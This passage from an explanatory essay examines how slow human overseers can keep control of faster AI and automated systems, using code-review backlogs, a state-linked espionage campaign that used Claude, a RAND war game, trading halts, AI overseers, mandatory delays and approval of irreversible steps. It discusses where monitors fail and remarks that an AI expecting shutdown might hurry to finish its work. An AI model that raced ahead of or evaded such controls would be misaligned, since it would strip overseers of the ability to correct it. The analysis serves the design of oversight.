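A slow party can also lose control gradually. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 lines of code an hour and a reviewer can check 400. After an eight-hour day, 4,800 lines are waiting, which is 12 hours of review. After five days the backlog is 60 hours, so a mistake in the newest code will go unnoticed for more than seven working days. Unlike the fixed delay in the tank example, this delay grows for as long as the machine writes faster than the person reads, and new code may meanwhile depend on the old mistakes.

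The company can let the queue grow, slow the machine down or review less carefully. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, human work such as review probably held back much of the code that AI tools added. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted.

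He and colleagues also found that these problems helped to slow the projects down later. This suggests people were accepting code faster than they could maintain it, although the study did not measure how carefully anyone reviewed it. The adopters chose to use Cursor, so some of the difference may come from other changes they made at the same time. The problem is hard to manage partly because nothing dramatic happened in most of these projects, whereas Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong.

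### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

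Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. A defender has to establish who is attacking and whom to warn, and much of that work happens at human speed. The attackers had a slow step too. Somebody had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported findings that were false or already public.

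Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details and had reason to present both the threat and its response as significant. The case is still informative because the human attackers kept some control over a much faster system by reserving a handful of decisions for themselves, and they apparently accepted that they could not follow the rest.

### A war game at machine speed

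Two fast systems can also provoke each other while their owners are still finding out what happened. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a war game about this. Experts played the United States and its allies against China and North Korea in a future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had military systems that could act without waiting for a person.

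The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also thought machines would be worse than people at reading the signals countries use to threaten or reassure each other, particularly signals to de-escalate. If a commander holds back a ship to show restraint, for example, a system instructed to exploit any gap in the enemy's line may treat the move as an opportunity.

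One game is weak evidence about how often this would happen. The players were not risking their own lives, and the designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave. But the game shows a danger that was absent from the earlier cases. Knight could have stopped its losses by switching off its own servers, whereas a country that switches off its defences during a crisis depends on the other side to do the same.

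### Automatic stops

The pause in 2010 worked because a computer could detect the problem and apply the remedy in time. An automatic stop like this can be as fast as the process it guards, and the slow party decides beforehand what should trigger it. The stop can also be set to act early. If a problem doubles every 10 minutes, a trigger set at a tenth of the original level stops it 33 minutes sooner. However, a lower trigger causes more false alarms, each of which interrupts useful work and gives somebody a reason to raise the trigger again.

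A trading halt in one market does not protect the markets it leaves out. While the futures market was recovering, a second shortage of buyers developed from 2:45, according to FOW, and some individual shares traded for as little as a cent. The SEC approved a wider rule in June 2010. It required all American exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

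A party that expects to be stopped may also change its behaviour beforehand. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading index fell by 7 per cent. The markets closed under the rule on its first day and again on its fourth, within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, though the market was also falling for other reasons. A fast AI system that expected a shutdown might similarly hurry to finish what it was doing.

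Some processes can't be stopped safely. A trading firm can wait for an hour with little harm, but an aircraft can't pause in mid-air and a hospital can't turn off its ventilators. Designers of processes that can't stop have to prepare a slower or simpler way to keep them running, and people have to be ready to take over.

### Fast overseers for slow principals

A person could instead appoint a second AI system, just as fast, to watch the first one and intervene. This overseer can handle situations that no simple trigger describes. In the tank example, it cuts the delay from a human's reaction time to a machine's. The person only has to tell the overseer what to protect, and because people's basic wishes change slowly, these instructions may not need frequent revision.

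The overseer runs into difficulty when it is unsure and wants to consult the principal. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions an hour, one of which is dangerous. If the overseer flags 95 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, it flags about 101 actions an hour. A person who needs three minutes to check each one can check 20 an hour. Either the queue grows, as with the code, or the overseer decides most cases alone. For one person to keep up, the overseer could flag no more than 0.2 per cent of all actions.

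An overseer that decides most cases alone needs good judgement, but Wiener argued that people who want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and wholly obedient cannot fully have both. His example was a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. A principal who sees the world mainly through an overseer's summaries is in a similar position to that master, and may keep the right to overrule the overseer but rarely know when to use it.

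Using several overseers with different training lowers the chance that all of them miss the same thing. Somebody still has to check the overseers, and a slow party can do this by sampling. If it picks 20 decisions at random each day and 10 per cent of all decisions are bad, it has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad decision a day. If only one in a thousand is bad, the chance is 2 per cent, so sampling can reveal an overseer that is generally unreliable but is likely to miss a rare disaster.

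### Mandatory delays

Automatic stops and fast overseers speed up the response. A mandatory delay slows the process itself, which reduces a instead of d in the tank example. Suppose an error doubles with each work cycle, and a cycle takes 10 minutes. If a rule allows only one cycle an hour, people have 87 minutes to respond instead of 14. Batch auctions and waiting periods between AI models work in much the same way.

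The length of the delay has to match what people are supposed to do during it. A committee that advised American regulators after the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A few seconds may be enough to break a loop between computers, but people need much longer to find out whether a report of war is true.

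For a delay to help, people also have to use the time. On the morning of Knight's losses, its system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error in the old program, the first about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Staff would probably not have acted on them even if a compulsory delay had given them another hour.

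A mandatory delay slows repairs as well as mistakes unless repairs are exempt. An exchange could hold every new order for a second but let traders cancel old ones immediately. Such an exemption is easy to apply when a computer can tell the two apart, but harder when a company wants to install an urgent security update, since the update might itself contain a fault. A delay also binds only those who obey it, which is the main difficulty with calls to slow AI development. A navy whose missile defences needed ten minutes for an officer's approval would lose its ships to an enemy that fired without that delay.

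### Human approval for irreversible steps

People can save their attention for actions they cannot undo. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 steps a day and a person needs ten minutes to consider each one. Approving every step would take about 1,667 hours of work for each day of steps. If only 20 of the steps are irreversible, approving those takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the system can do everything else at full speed.

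Nuclear weapons show how much reversibility matters. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, explains that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, the president had to make the final decision within a few minutes, and nobody could call a missile back. Launching the weapons and committing to the attack became a single decision, so human approval remained but gave much less protection. Keeping a person in charge of the final step therefore works better when designers keep that step separate and allow enough time for it.

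The person must also have grounds for refusing a request. Someone who has approved 500 requests without a problem will probably check the next one less carefully. The fast system usually prepares the request and chooses which facts and options to include. It also has far more subjective time to build the case for a step than the person has to consider it. An independent overseer could prepare the case against the step, which would at least give the person two accounts to compare.

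It can be hard to tell which steps are irreversible. A company can return one unwanted purchase, but it may go bankrupt if it makes 50,000 in a morning. Each of Knight's orders was small enough to look harmless, and so was each sale by the mutual fund in 2010. Rules about single actions therefore need to be combined with limits on the total, which a computer has to enforce because a person would notice too late. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.
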